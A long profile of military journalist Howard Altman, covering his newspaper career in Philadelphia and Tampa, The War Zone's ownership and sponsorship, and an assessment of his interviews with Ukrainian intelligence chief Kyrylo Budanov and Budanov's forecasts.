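# Howard Altman: Military Reporter and Senior Staff Writer at The War Zone

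## From city newspapers to Military Times

Howard Altman is an American journalist who writes about military affairs. Since the spring of 2022 he has been a senior staff writer at The War Zone, a website that covers weapons, aircraft and armed conflict. People who follow the war in Ukraine read him mostly for his frequent reports on the fighting and his interviews with Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence agency when the first interview appeared in November 2021. Altman previously worked for local newspapers, first in Philadelphia and then in Tampa, Florida. His years in Tampa did the most to shape his military reporting, because of the US military presence there.

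### Two headquarters in Tampa

MacDill Air Force Base, at the southern end of the city, houses the headquarters of two US combatant commands. A combatant command controls forces from several military services, either for a part of the world or for a kind of task. US Central Command (CENTCOM) directs US forces in the Middle East and nearby regions. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) trains and equips special operations forces such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy's SEALs.

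A good deal of American war planning happens a few miles from downtown Tampa. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the local public radio station WUSF (2025) reported that most of the planning and coordination for the strikes ran out of the city. It also had to explain what CENTCOM was, since many people did not know. FOX 13's *Inside CENTCOM* covered US operations in Iran through their effect on security at MacDill Air Force Base, CENTCOM's headquarters, which had raised its security to the second-highest level in a week with two potential threats against it. MacDill's news page also mixes military and local news, covering both Adm. Brad Cooper's takeover of CENTCOM from Gen. Michael Erik Kurilla at the Tampa Convention Center and the base's hurricane rehearsals.

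This is an unusual beat for a newspaper reporter. The generals' staffs live in the area and hold their ceremonies in public halls, and if one of their officers is arrested, the Tampa police have the report. But the operations are thousands of miles away, so a Tampa reporter, like one in Washington, depends on what officials will tell him about them. Altman's stories from these years show both the local access and the reliance on officials.

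### Philadelphia City Paper

Altman's earlier career had little to do with the armed forces. He joined Philadelphia City Paper, an alternative weekly, as news editor about eight years before he took charge, and became executive editor in June 2002, according to *Editorial Change at City Paper* (2003), a press release from the paper's publisher on the website of the Association of Alternative Newsweeklies (AAN). He became editor in chief on March 29, 2003. City Paper fired him about fifteen months later, in June 2004, according to an AAN item about his successor, which gave no reason.

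Altman has fond memories of City Paper. When it closed in October 2015, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*City Paper will cease publication next Thursday*, 2015) that every politician running for office had to stop by its newsroom. The staff once served duck to Bob Casey, a former governor of Pennsylvania, because he had kept ducking a reporter's request for an interview. Altman and the paper's founder, Bruce Schimmel, blamed much of its decline on Craigslist, the free listings website that took away its classified advertising. By then Altman had spent years at daily newspapers, which were also losing classified revenue.

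Altman was on the City Paper staff during the attacks of September 11, 2001, which gave him a subject he covered for the next decade. According to an AAN report that week, the paper emptied its newsroom that day and sent reporters into the streets of Philadelphia and to New York and Washington. Soon afterwards, Altman began writing about jihadi websites. According to his Daily Beast author page, *Howard Altman*, he "broke the story" that the website of the Saudi Binladin Group, the construction company of Osama bin Laden's family, had a pre-set expiration date of September 11, 2001. The page also credits him with more than 50 journalism awards but does not list them.

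The claim about the website sounds more significant than it is. TechTaxi's *Surfers invited to 'buy a piece' of terrorist's website* (2006) reports that Shrimpo, a firm then hosting the expired address and selling advertising space on it, gave the same expiry date. This is weak outside support, because Shrimpo's sales pitch depended entirely on that date, and it doesn't show whether Altman was first with the story.

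Companies register web addresses for whole years, so each address expires on an anniversary of its registration. If the site's address did expire on September 11, 2001, somebody registered it on a September 11 at least a year earlier. For this to be a sign of foreknowledge, that person would have had to know the date of the attacks by then, but the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, found that the hijackers settled on it only in August 2001. The match is most likely a coincidence, with odds of roughly one in 365 for any single address. Altman's biography does not suggest otherwise, but conspiracy theorists took up the date.

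### The Tampa Tribune and The Daily Beast

After Philadelphia, Altman moved to the Tampa Tribune, one of the city's two daily newspapers, where he helped create the Continuous News Desk. This joint desk handled print, web and broadcast news for the newspaper, its website TBO.com and the television station WFLA. *Howard Altman Joins MRE Board*, from the journalists' association Military Reporters and Editors, credits the desk with changing how news reached people in a large market. The association was welcoming a new board member, so its praise may be generous.

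While he was an editor in this newsroom, he wrote three articles on al Qaeda in the last three months of 2009 for The Daily Beast, a national news website. One of them, *The Man Teaching the Taliban New Terror Tactics* (2009), profiled Mustafa abu al-Yazid, bin Laden's former accountant. The other two show how he worked on a subject he could not observe directly.

*Al Qaeda's Web Revival* (2009) was about al-Ekhlaas, an online forum that al Qaeda had used to recruit members and raise money from 2004, according to the investigator Evan Kohlmann. The forum went dark on September 10, 2008. A year later, on the eve of the 9/11 anniversary, a site with the same name appeared at an address registered through Namecheap, a Los Angeles company. It was unclear whether the new site was genuine. It had the old forum's passwords and data, which suggested that its operator had a copy of the original database.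 But al Qaeda's two media arms told their followers to stay away, and bin Laden's latest message did not appear there, although earlier ones had.

Altman collected guesses about who was behind the site. Kohlmann thought it was almost certainly a fraud, the work of a foreign intelligence service or private vigilantes. Another tracker, Joseph Shahda, believed private individuals were responsible, because he thought a spy agency would not have set up a hoax so easy to expose. The administrator of a website sympathetic to jihadis told The Daily Beast that he suspected Saudi Arabia first, then the United States and Israel. The FBI and the CIA declined to comment. Altman left the question open, which was fair on this evidence. He also told readers that Kohlmann did paid work for the FBI and Scotland Yard, which mattered because the suspects included intelligence services.

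The reporting also had a small effect. Namecheap's lawyer told Altman that the company had begun an internal review of the address after hearing from The Daily Beast, and that to his knowledge no police or intelligence agency had been in touch about it. The headline and opening paragraphs are harder to defend, because they present the return of an al Qaeda forum as a new front in the war on terror. Readers learn only further down that nearly everyone Altman interviewed thought the forum was a fake.

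*Al Qaeda's Flight 253 Blueprint* (2009) appeared on December 26, the day after a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. Altman reported that al Qaeda's magazine in Yemen had published an article in late October urging attacks on Western airports and aircraft. His source was a translation that Kohlmann had released that same day. MEMRI, a Washington research institute that translates Middle Eastern media, had already written about the article on November 5, and Altman noted that the security firm STRATFOR had analyzed it a month earlier. His contribution was speed and interviews with two former CIA officers. Charles Faddis saw a link in al Qaeda's new wish to encourage attacks by many people acting on their own. Larry Johnson thought the group's training was so poor that most such plots would fail.

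"Blueprint" is too strong a word for this. Altman wrote that nobody yet knew whether Abdulmutallab had ever seen the magazine, and Kohlmann said it was hard to tell whether there was an explicit connection. A quotation from Kohlmann in the article also misidentifies the target of an earlier al Qaeda bomber as Saudi Arabia's interior minister, Prince Nayif. The target was the deputy interior minister, Muhammad bin Naif, as MEMRI reported. Such problems are common when a reporter writes within a day of an attack and relies heavily on one translator, as Altman did.

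### The military beat

Altman later returned to reporting and took over the Tribune's military coverage, which included CENTCOM, SOCOM and special operations forces in general. Some of his stories were very local. *Largo Man's Labors of Love*, a light feature, profiles a food truck owner in a town near Tampa who edited articles on irregular warfare for a website between orders of pit beef. The website's contributors included Gen. Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking military officer.

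The Tampa Bay Times bought the Tribune in May 2016 and shut it down. Altman moved to the Times as a senior writer and kept his beat, according to his biography on The Drive. In 2018 he joined the board of Military Reporters and Editors, a Washington-based association of nearly 300 journalists, academics and public affairs staff who specialize in national security.

Altman then joined Military Times, a news organization read mostly by service members, veterans and their families. It also publishes Army Times, Navy Times and Air Force Times. He rose to senior managing editor. At an event for Military Veterans in Journalism's *(Virtual) Journey through America's Newsrooms*, he and three colleagues who had served talked about the difficulties of covering the military and the place of veterans in a newsroom.

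He kept writing while he edited. Qwoted's *Howard Altman*, a profile on a service that connects journalists with sources, lists 86 of his articles at Military Times and 14 at its three sister titles. His stories from August 2020 show the range of his reporting. On August 4 he wrote about Alize Acevedo, a former sailor who had received a medal for helping a drunken shipmate on shore leave. Strangers had harassed her online because the Navy's news story about the award was wrong, and the Navy had now corrected the record. On August 17 he reported a firefight in Syria, where a patrol of US and allied Syrian troops came under fire after government forces at a checkpoint had promised it safe passage. The same day he reported that the bomb disposal team from MacDill had collected a French air-to-air missile from an airport in Lakeland, east of Tampa.

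The account of the firefight came from US defense officials, and Altman could not check from Florida who fired first. This is a weakness of covering a distant war from its headquarters. But he did not simply take the commands at their word. When CENTCOM's special operations arm blamed hackers for a message on its Twitter account, he reported in Military Times that there had been no hack, and officials apologized for the message.

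### An arrest in Tampa

The strengths of his reporting are clearest in Military Times' *Turkish CENTCOM advisor accused of drugging and tying up woman who died* (July 29, 2020). Tampa police had arrested a Turkish army major after a woman died in his apartment. The major was Turkey's senior representative to the coalition at CENTCOM, which the United States assembled from some 50 countries after September 11 to fight jihadi groups. Altman obtained the police report and based the article on it. According to the report, the major told detectives that the woman had been behaving erratically, that he had tied her up on three days to stop her leaving, and that he had put melatonin, a sleep aid, in her water. He faced three felony counts of false imprisonment and three misdemeanor counts of battery.

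Altman confirmed the man's position with CENTCOM's spokesman and the state of the investigation with the police. He also tried the Turkish consulate, which did not answer, and checked the jail records for a defense lawyer, but none was listed. The article attributes the allegations to the police or to the major's own statement, and notes that the autopsy had not yet produced a cause of death. "Drugging" in the headline refers to the melatonin, but a reader could easily think it meant something worse.

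Other outlets quickly picked up the story. The Tampa Bay Times ran the same text a day later, and Turkish Minute, a news site about Turkey, credited Military Times. In October a prosecutor told the judge that Turkey had agreed to take jurisdiction, according to FOX 13's *Turkish government wants CENTCOM advisor to face charges in Turkey, not U.S* (2020). By then it had emerged that the woman was the major's wife.

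The legal basis was a status of forces agreement, a treaty that settles which country's courts try soldiers stationed abroad. NATO's agreement gives a soldier's own country the first right to try him when the victim is a member of his family. Luz Nagle, a law professor at Stetson University, gave a more political reason for such agreements in the Tampa Bay Times article *Turkish CentCom officer will go to Turkey to answer for wife's false imprisonment* (Sullivan, 2020): "we don't want to fight with our allies." Florida dropped its charges and the major went into Turkish custody (FOX 13, *CENTCOM advisor sent back to Turkey; local charges dropped*). As of October, Florida had not charged him with murder.

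A reporter in Washington would have had little reason to read Tampa arrest records that week. Altman knew what a "senior national representative" at CENTCOM was and whom to call at the police department and the command. Unusually, the documents were also local, so he did not have to rely on a military spokesman for the substance of the story.

Altman had left Military Times by the spring of 2022. He was briefly a contributing writer for Coffee or Die Magazine, which the veteran-founded Black Rifle Coffee Company published, and he sat on the advisory board of Military Veterans in Journalism. The War Zone hired him that spring, within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

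## The War Zone and its separation from The Drive

When Altman joined The War Zone in 2022, the defense site had no web address of its own, so his articles ran at thedrive.com alongside car reviews and auto industry news. In *Bon Voyage to The War Zone, Now an Independent Site*, Cheromcha (2024) wrote that people often asked him, as The Drive's editor, how a car site came to cover wars better than major news organizations did. He answered that this coverage was the work of The War Zone, a separate team that shared the address.

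### How a car site came to cover wars

Before founding The War Zone, Tyler Rogoway ran his own site, AviationIntel.com, and then edited Foxtrot Alpha, the defense section of the car blog Jalopnik. In April 2016 the magazine publisher Time Inc. (2016) announced that it had hired him to cover defense and aviation for The Drive, a car site it had launched seven months earlier. Matt Bean, the executive in charge, explained that his own job was to find new groups of readers and that he could not think of a subject developing faster than Rogoway's. The Drive then had about 2.5 million visitors a month and was trying to grow. Foxtrot Alpha was already popular, so it was reasonable to expect that stories about fighter jets would draw readers to another car site.

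The War Zone went live in early May 2016. Rogoway wrote everything himself at first, and Joseph Trevithick joined him in early 2017. Three years after the launch, the two were still the site's entire content team, Rogoway wrote in TWZ's *Letter From The Editor About An Exciting New Phase*.

Cheromcha later called the arrangement a "shotgun marriage" and blamed it on "(now dead) puppet masters", presumably Time Inc., which the publisher Meredith took over in 2018. He promised to tell the full story another day.

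### Flash, North, Brookline, Recurrent

Meredith soon began selling Time Inc.'s titles. That December, Roush (2018), in *Meredith sells The Drive, seeks $10-$15 million for Money*, relayed a New York Post report that Meredith had sold The Drive, a car site, to a private equity firm. The buyer was Flash Equity. The sale included Rogoway's site, The War Zone, which Flash Equity's announcement, carried by citybizlist, listed among The Drive's "editorial verticals" (sections devoted to one subject).

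In 2020, Rogoway told readers in *Letter From The Editor* that "our company, Brookline Media" had bought Task & Purpose, a news site for service members and veterans. Task & Purpose described Brookline as a new, venture-backed organization. In June 2021, the investment firm North Equity put The Drive, Task & Purpose and its other titles under a new parent company, Recurrent Ventures. Hebert (2021) announced the change for the firm in *Recurrent Ventures Named the New Parent Company of Popular Science, The Drive*.

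The four apparent owners in less than three years were probably the same group of investors. Andrew Perlman was chief executive of Flash Equity when it bought The Drive. He was also a managing partner of North Equity, which Hebert says began in late 2018 to make that same purchase, and he now runs Recurrent. Brookline's place is less clear, but it was most likely an earlier name for North Equity, since Hebert lists Task & Purpose in North Equity's portfolio. If the investors were the same throughout, The War Zone got new owners in 2018, and the creation of Recurrent in 2021 was a reorganization.

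In the spring that Altman arrived, the investment company Blackstone led a $300 million funding round for Recurrent, according to Hebert (2022) in *Recurrent, Leading High-Growth Digital Media Company Secures $300M in New Funding*. Weil, the law firm that advised Blackstone, described it as a minority stake.

### The move of January 30, 2024

On January 30, 2024, The War Zone moved to twz.com. Cheromcha's announcement that day was partly a set of instructions:

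- The address thewarzone.com also led to the new site.
- Links to old War Zone stories redirected to the new address, so bookmarks still worked.
- Readers who commented on stories could use their existing login on both sites.
- The Drive kept links to The War Zone in its upper right corner and navigation bar for a short period.

The redirects preserved the links to nearly two years of Altman's reporting. The login mattered because The War Zone has an unusually busy comment section, where weekend open discussion threads now average well over 4,000 comments each.

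Cheromcha admitted that jumping between two sites would annoy some readers, but he thought the split was worth it, partly for technical reasons. The same website had to support two brands with very different needs, which made upgrades to The War Zone's landing page nearly impossible. In the spring of 2022, Rogoway had promised readers a full navigation menu in TWZ's *Letter From The Editor* about a change of publishing software. They got it almost two years later, with the new site.

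The mix of cars and weapons was also hard to sell to advertisers. Cheromcha wrote that this had kept both sites from profiting from more than five years of growth and reinvesting the money in their work. He also wrote that sharing a domain kept both sites' stories from getting proper exposure to new readers on Google. He didn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a search engine has more trouble identifying a site's strengths when it covers both cars and weapons.

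The advertising argument has the best support, since the new site opened with a defense company as its sponsor. There is less evidence that the move increased traffic from Google. In TWZ's *Letter From The Editor* for the launch, Rogoway wrote that nearly half of the audience came straight to the homepage, and he gave roughly the same share in 2026. A surge of new readers from search would have lowered that share. But search traffic to news sites generally fell in these years, so the move may still have prevented some losses.

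### What "independent" meant

The War Zone became independent of The Drive, with its own address, design and brand, but Recurrent owned both sites before and after the move. Cheromcha's headline called The War Zone "an independent site", and in the article he thanked "our parent company" for paying to build it. *Leading defense news outlet, The War Zone, relaunches as TWZ.com*, a press release by Hebert (2024) issued two days later, described the site as both a "fully standalone media brand" and "owned and operated by Recurrent".

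Recurrent still owned The War Zone in 2026. TWZ's *Editorial Standards*, revised that March, placed the site within "the Recurrent Ventures team". *Dwell, Domino And Business Of Home Acquired By Ziff Davis* (Chowdhry, 2026) reported that Recurrent sold Dwell, Domino, Business of Home and Popular Science to the media company Ziff Davis around the start of May. The War Zone was not part of the deal. Adweek's *How Recurrent Ventures Rebuilt Itself* (2026) reported that the company was building its business around military and auto titles, which makes The War Zone more central to its owner than before. No later sale of the site is known.

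Rogoway says that TWZ's owner, Recurrent, does not influence its journalism. In the site's tenth-anniversary *Letter From The Editor*, in May 2026, he praised Recurrent's management for being absent when he did not need them and wrote, "They don't screw with our program." Recurrent also bars owners, investors and advertisers from dictating what its editors publish, according to the guidelines of TWZ's sister site We Are The Mighty.

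Debenedetti (2025), in *Katherine Torres-Pummill Named GM of Recurrent's Military Vertical*, wrote that the new general manager would oversee "content and revenue operations" for The War Zone and two other sites. This seems to conflict with the site's own standards, under which editorial and business operations are strictly separate. The phrase may be loose corporate language, and Rogoway named this manager as one of the two best he had worked with. Still, the evidence for editorial independence comes almost entirely from people who work for Recurrent.

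### Eight million of what?

Hebert's February 2024 release put The War Zone's audience at "nearly 8 million monthly visitors". In its original tenth-anniversary statement, issued through Business Wire on May 4, 2026, TWZ (2026) claimed around eight million readers a month. But in his anniversary letter to readers, Rogoway wrote that the site averages around eight million *page views* a month, with peaks as high as 16 million.

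Each page opened counts as a page view, but a visitor is counted only once a month, so on a site whose readers return every day, page views should outnumber visitors several times over. Rogoway's version is more believable because it matches an earlier figure he gave. In TWZ's *Letter From The Editor* for the fifth anniversary, in 2021, he expected "well over 100,000,000 page views" that year, or a little more than eight million a month. If he is right, well under eight million people read the site in a typical month, and the anniversary statement reported page views as readers. The 2024 figure may contain the same mistake, though traffic could also have been higher that winter.

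The two letters also suggest that traffic in 2026 was about the same as five years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Rogoway's remark that the site is "growing faster than ever". He may have meant its staff and video channel.

In the anniversary statement, TWZ said that its years of reporting on the threat from drones had "contributed deeply" to the attention that the public and Congress now pay to the subject, and that its work drives discussion in congressional hearings and Pentagon briefing rooms. The statement does not name a hearing, a member of Congress or an article. The War Zone did write about small drones early and often, and people in the defense industry do read it, so some influence is likely, but the statement is publicity and gives no evidence of how much. The statement also made official the name TWZ, which readers and staff had used as shorthand for years.

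### A drone maker as launch sponsor

General Atomics Aeronautical Systems sponsored the new site in 2024. The company makes the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that the US military has used for years, and drones are one of The War Zone's main subjects. In his launch letter, Rogoway called the pairing "a great match". He wrote that General Atomics led in uncrewed aircraft and that his site led in writing about them.

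It is also a plain conflict of interest, because a company was paying for a site that reports on its products, its competitors and the Pentagon's purchasing decisions. Readers had particular reason to notice because the editor in chief, not the sales department, gave the thanks. In Hebert's release, Rogoway added that the new site would help to "better serve our audience and the defense industry at large". A defense reporter's duty is to the audience, whose interests sometimes conflict with the industry's.

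Neither Rogoway nor General Atomics seems to have answered this concern directly. Under TWZ's general policy, the editorial team alone decides what to cover, and sponsored articles are clearly labeled and produced outside the newsroom. Articles must disclose whether a private company paid for any part of a reporting trip. However, the policy does not require a news article about an advertiser to mention the advertising, which is the disclosure that would matter most here. Rogoway wrote in 2026 that the editorial side can also veto any advertisement, which protects readers from bad ads but does not address advertisers' pressure on coverage.

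There is no public evidence that the sponsorship changed the coverage. TWZ's archive on General Atomics shows that the site was already writing regularly about the company's drones in 2020, so frequent articles after 2024 don't show that the sponsorship had an effect. Some of the later coverage was unwelcome news for the company. Trevithick (2025), in *What Air Defenses Do The Houthis In Yemen Actually Have?*, reported that Houthi fighters had brought down an "alarming number" of Reapers, with six confirmed or suspected losses in about five weeks by one US official's count. This is only weak evidence in the site's favor, because every defense outlet had to cover those losses, and sponsors are more likely to affect the choice of minor stories or the questions a reporter doesn't ask. Nobody appears to have compared the site's treatment of General Atomics and its competitors before and after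 the deal, which would be necessary to detect that kind of influence.

The practice is common in the trade. Breaking Defense, a competitor, runs sponsored posts by General Atomics that promote the company's aircraft. The War Zone's dependence on such companies also seems likely to last, because even the paid supporter tier that Rogoway announced in 2026 allows up to one ad per article, from a direct sponsor.

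The problem affects Altman's work less than that of colleagues who cover US aircraft programs. His drone coverage is mostly about the war in Ukraine, where most of the drones flown are Ukrainian, Russian or Iranian designs.

### Altman's place in a staff of five

TWZ's *The Team* listed five people in November 2026: Rogoway, Trevithick as deputy editor, Altman as senior staff writer, Thomas Newdick as staff writer and Kyle Gunn as social media editor. The page was out of date, because Gunn had left by that spring for Task & Purpose's YouTube channel. TWZ had introduced Ian Ellis-Jones, an analyst who makes maps and charts of military deployments, as his replacement. Rogoway also put the editorial team at five in May. TWZ uses outside contributors as well, but Altman is one of only four staff members whose main job is to write and edit articles.

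Altman was an unusual choice because he had spent most of his career at newspapers. Rogoway had written in 2019 that the site was a poor fit for most traditional reporters with a narrow beat, and he looked instead for enthusiasts with odd backgrounds. Trevithick came from the website War Is Boring, and Newdick had edited an aviation magazine. Rogoway called Altman "an old-school national security reporter with a deep Rolodex of sources" when he announced his arrival. Altman was to work across everything the site covers, while Dan Parsons, who started a week later, was to cover land weapons, special operations and helicopters. Parsons was no longer on the team page in 2026.

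The War Zone became known for open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from publicly available material such as satellite images, flight tracking data, procurement documents and social media videos. A small staff can do this quickly from a desk, but it works less well for learning what a government intends or what a commander thinks. That requires sources who will talk to a reporter, and Altman brought such contacts to the site.

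Rogoway says that he has edited all but about a dozen of the site's nearly 11,000 articles, and that other team members contribute to almost every story, including those with a single byline. Headlines, background passages and technical judgments in Altman's articles may therefore be partly the work of others. His interviews are most clearly his own work.

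## The interviews with Kyrylo Budanov

Altman has interviewed Budanov for three publications since November 2021, when Budanov was little known outside Ukraine. The first interview is probably Altman's best-known story, because in it Budanov warned of the Russian invasion three months before it began. In the later interviews, Budanov made some good forecasts and some very bad ones.

### The general and his agency

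Budanov headed the Main Intelligence Directorate of Ukraine's defense ministry, known as the GUR or HUR, from August 2020 to January 2026. Besides collecting military intelligence, the agency has raided Russian territory and helped develop Ukraine's drone boats. It also takes part in prisoner exchanges with Russia, and the two sides used the channel for those exchanges in May 2022 to negotiate the surrender of Ukrainian soldiers at the Azovstal steel plant, according to Meduza's *From master spy to lead negotiator* (2026).

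Budanov came up through the agency's special forces, which he joined in 2007. Kovalenko reports in *Kyrylo Budanov is a man of peace*, a profile for the Ukrainian site Babel, that Budanov was wounded three times after Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. The last wound shattered his elbow, and he went to Walter Reed, a US military hospital, for rehabilitation. In 2016 he led a raid into occupied Crimea to destroy Russian helicopters and other equipment. Russian special forces ambushed his group, which killed two of the attackers and escaped without reaching its target. He was 34 when President Volodymyr Zelensky put him in charge of the GUR, and The Nation reported that critics thought he was too young. Altman was interviewing a combatant who had a strong interest in how Americans saw the war.

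### The warning of November 2021

Altman (2022) recalled in *Ukraine's Intel Chief* that he met Budanov in a Washington hotel. Budanov had come with Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksii Reznikov, to see the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Altman and Budanov spoke through an interpreter on the morning of Saturday, November 20, 2021, and Military Times (2021) published the story the same day. Budanov said that Russia had more than 92,000 troops around Ukraine and was preparing to attack by the end of January or the beginning of February.

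Budanov expected Russia to first try to bring down Ukraine's government from within. He blamed Moscow for protests against COVID-19 vaccination and for stirring up anger over energy supplies, and he saw the migrant crisis on the Polish border with Belarus as part of the same effort. If that failed, he expected an invasion that would begin with airstrikes, artillery and armor, followed by airborne assaults in the east, landings from the sea at Odesa and Mariupol, and a smaller push through Belarus.

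Budanov also supplied a map of the expected attack. The blog post *Putins Ukrainian plans* (2021) copied the article along with a caption that describes Ukraine as surrounded by battalion tactical groups. These were the Russian army's basic fighting units at the time, each with several hundred soldiers and its own armor and artillery.

Altman asked the Russian embassy for comment that Saturday and got no reply. The Pentagon would not discuss Budanov's assessment and pointed to remarks by Austin, who had told reporters, "We are not sure exactly what Mr. Putin is up to." Altman also quoted Reznikov, who had told The Washington Post a day earlier that it was unclear whether Putin had decided to attack. This was the most useful context in the article because it showed that Ukraine's defense minister was less certain than the intelligence chief traveling with him.

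The article has weaknesses too. The embassy had only a few hours on a weekend to respond, and no outside analyst assessed whether Russia could carry out such a plan. But Altman included Budanov's requests for Patriot missile batteries, jamming devices and more sanctions, so readers could see what Budanov hoped to gain from the warning.

### How the warning has aged

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's defense intelligence chief* reported the forecast and noted that the defense ministry's count was about 90,000 troops. Moscow strongly disputed the forecast, according to Altman. Ukraine's political leaders were also skeptical. On the night of the invasion, Budanov and his wife watched the clock, worried that he would lose his job if nothing happened, according to *Ukraine intel chief predicted Russia’s war. He says Crimea will be retaken* (2023). Reznikov, however, came to accept the date. He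 told parliament that Russia would most likely be ready to escalate at the end of January but stressed that escalation was not inevitable (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence says late January most probable time for Russia's escalation*).

The invasion on February 24, 2022 made Budanov's reputation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits him with describing the plan of attack that Moscow ended up using, which is too generous. Altman wrote in March 2022 that much of the plan on the map had not happened, which he attributed to Ukrainian resistance and poor Russian planning and execution.

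Budanov's published forecast also missed Russia's main effort. The article never mentions an attack on Kyiv. In Ukrinform's *It's realistic to quickly achieve a ceasefire, but not peace* (2025), Budanov called the airborne landing at Hostomel, an airfield just outside the capital, the heart of the whole Russian operation. The ground troops meant to link up with it came through Belarus, which he had expected to be a smaller route. Yet in the same conversation he cited his 2021 interview, which he misdated to October, as proof that he had shown in advance where Russia would attack.

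### Sources in the Kremlin and a request for jets

A month into the war, on March 27, 2022, Coffee or Die published a much longer interview. Budanov told Altman that Ukraine had sources in Russia's army, its political circles and Putin's own administration. He said his hackers could see into the whole Russian defense industry. He also described Russian plans for the 30th and 60th days of the war. When Altman asked how he had obtained them, Budanov laughed and said it was a secret.

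Nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could check this claim. Budanov's correct warning is only weak evidence for a spy in the Kremlin, because he had said in 2021 that his estimate of the timing was almost the same as the Americans'. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since the claim could make Russian officials look for traitors among themselves. Altman was too trusting when he wrote, without attributing it to Budanov, that these sources had told Ukraine in November how and when Russia planned to attack.

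Altman handled Budanov's request for aircraft much better. Budanov wanted fifth-generation fighters, which in the US arsenal are the F-22 and F-35, and dismissed fourth-generation jets as outdated. Altman told him some people in the Pentagon doubted Ukrainians could fly and maintain such planes. "They're mistaken," Budanov said. Altman then asked a senior US defense official about the request at that day's press briefing. The official had not heard of it and said the subject had not come up when Austin spoke with Reznikov the day before.

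A reader could conclude from a second source's answer to one question that Budanov was publicly lobbying for something his government had not formally asked for, at least not in that call. The American-made fighters that Ukraine eventually received were F-16s, which are fourth-generation jets.

### An hour of questions and answers

Altman's next long interview with Budanov was for his new employer, The War Zone, which ran it as a lightly edited transcript titled *Ukraine’s Intel Chief On How The War Ends, Putin’s Nuclear Threats*. It took place on a Friday, almost certainly October 28, 2022. Budanov said the war was in its ninth month, which began on October 24, and the US elections of November 8 were still ahead. November 4 would also fit, and Altman later placed the conversation in November, but October 28 fits better with Budanov's expectation that the fight for Kherson would last until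 the end of the next month.

Altman asked more than 60 questions in an hour, and a transcript lets readers see how Budanov avoided some of them. Asked who had attacked the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to Crimea, he suggested that Russians sometimes blow up their own buildings. Altman asked whether he was denying Ukrainian involvement. "I'm not confirming or disproving," Budanov said. In a normal news story this would probably have shrunk to a line saying that he declined to comment, and the attempt to point at Russia would have disappeared. (In 2026 a caption in one of Altman's articles stated flatly that Budanov had engineered the attack.)

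The format also preserves the exact wording and timing of forecasts, so it is easier to hold the speaker to them.

The drawback of publishing a transcript is that nobody else gets to respond. Budanov put Russia's dead at 65,765, a more precise figure than any estimate of enemy losses can support, and said in the same answer that his agency did not count Ukraine's. The transcript offers no American or independent figure for comparison. Its bracketed notes explain where towns are and what a dirty bomb is, but they don't test his claims. This matters much more for his claims of fact than for his forecasts, which events will test. A single call to the Pentagon had added a great deal to the article on fighter jets.

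### Checking the forecasts

The first interview and the October 2022 transcript contain nine predictions specific enough to check.

| Made in | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2021 | Attack by late January or early February 2022 | Russia invaded on February 24 | Right, but about three weeks early |
| Nov. 2021 | Landing from the sea at Odesa | No landing took place | Wrong |
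| Nov. 2021 | Landing from the sea at Mariupol | US officials reported a landing on the coast west of the city | Roughly right |
| Nov. 2021 | Airborne assaults in the east | The main airborne assault was at Hostomel, near Kyiv | Wrong place |
| Nov. 2021 | Smaller push through Belarus | The main drive on Kyiv came through Belarus | Right route, wrong size |
| Oct. 2022 | Fight for Kherson City to last until the end of November | Ukrainian troops entered on November 11, after Russia withdrew | Right, slightly late |
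| Oct. 2022 | Russia would damage only the road and locks of the Kakhovka dam, if it acted at all | Blasts damaged the road and gates during the November retreat, but the dam collapsed in June 2023 | Right at first, then far too mild |
| Oct. 2022 | Russia would fire Iranian ballistic missiles within about a month | Russia had none by June 2023, by Budanov's own account | Wrong |
| Oct. 2022 | Ukraine would retake Crimea and restore its 1991 borders in 2023 | Russia still occupied Crimea in October 2025 | Wrong |

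The first line depends a little on wording. Military Times wrote that Russia was preparing for an attack by those dates, while Altman wrote in 2022 that Russia planned to be *ready* by then. Budanov may have been exactly right under the second wording. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the collapse of the dam, so the line about it covers only the scale of the damage, not who caused it.

Budanov's forecasts were most accurate for near-term events that were already under way. Ukrainian troops were pressing toward Kherson when he spoke, and he knew their plans. His worst forecast, on Crimea, was about an offensive that had not started and required weapons Ukraine did not yet have. He repeated that forecast in January 2023, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 4, 2025* (2025) still listed Crimea as occupied.

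Several of Budanov's wrong predictions would have helped Ukraine's case for aid. The threat of Iranian missiles was an argument for more air defense, and a promise of victory within a year was an argument for sending weapons quickly. But some were probably honest mistakes. In 2021 he played down the threat from Belarus, which he would have exaggerated if he had been trying to frighten Washington.

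Altman went back to these forecasts, which reporters too rarely do. In The War Zone's *Russia Plotting To Assassinate Prigozhin, Ukraine’s Spy Boss Tells Us*, from late June 2023, he asked whether Budanov still expected to retake Crimea and restore the 1991 borders that year. Budanov said Ukraine would do everything possible. Altman pointed out that this was no guarantee, and Budanov answered that only God could give one. Altman also asked about the Iranian missiles and learned that none had arrived.

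### Wagner, North Korea and Venezuela

The June 2023 interview came days after Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary company, had launched and abandoned a march on Moscow. Budanov said that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had orders to kill Prigozhin and would need time to carry them out. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. The crash is suggestive but doesn't prove that the order existed, and the Kremlin denied any part in it. Budanov also said in the interview that Russia planned no large transfer of Wagner troops to Belarus, but thousands of them were there within weeks.

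Altman's most valuable later scoop was about North Korea. On October 17, 2024, Budanov told him that nearly 11,000 North Korean infantry were training in eastern Russia, that they would be ready to fight on November 1, and that the first 2,600 would go to the Kursk region, where Ukraine held Russian territory. *Nearly 11,000 North Korean Troops In Russia Preparing To Enter The Fight* (Altman, 2024) reported that hours earlier Zelensky had put the number at about 10,000. Altman also asked the Pentagon's spokesman, who could not confirm the reports.

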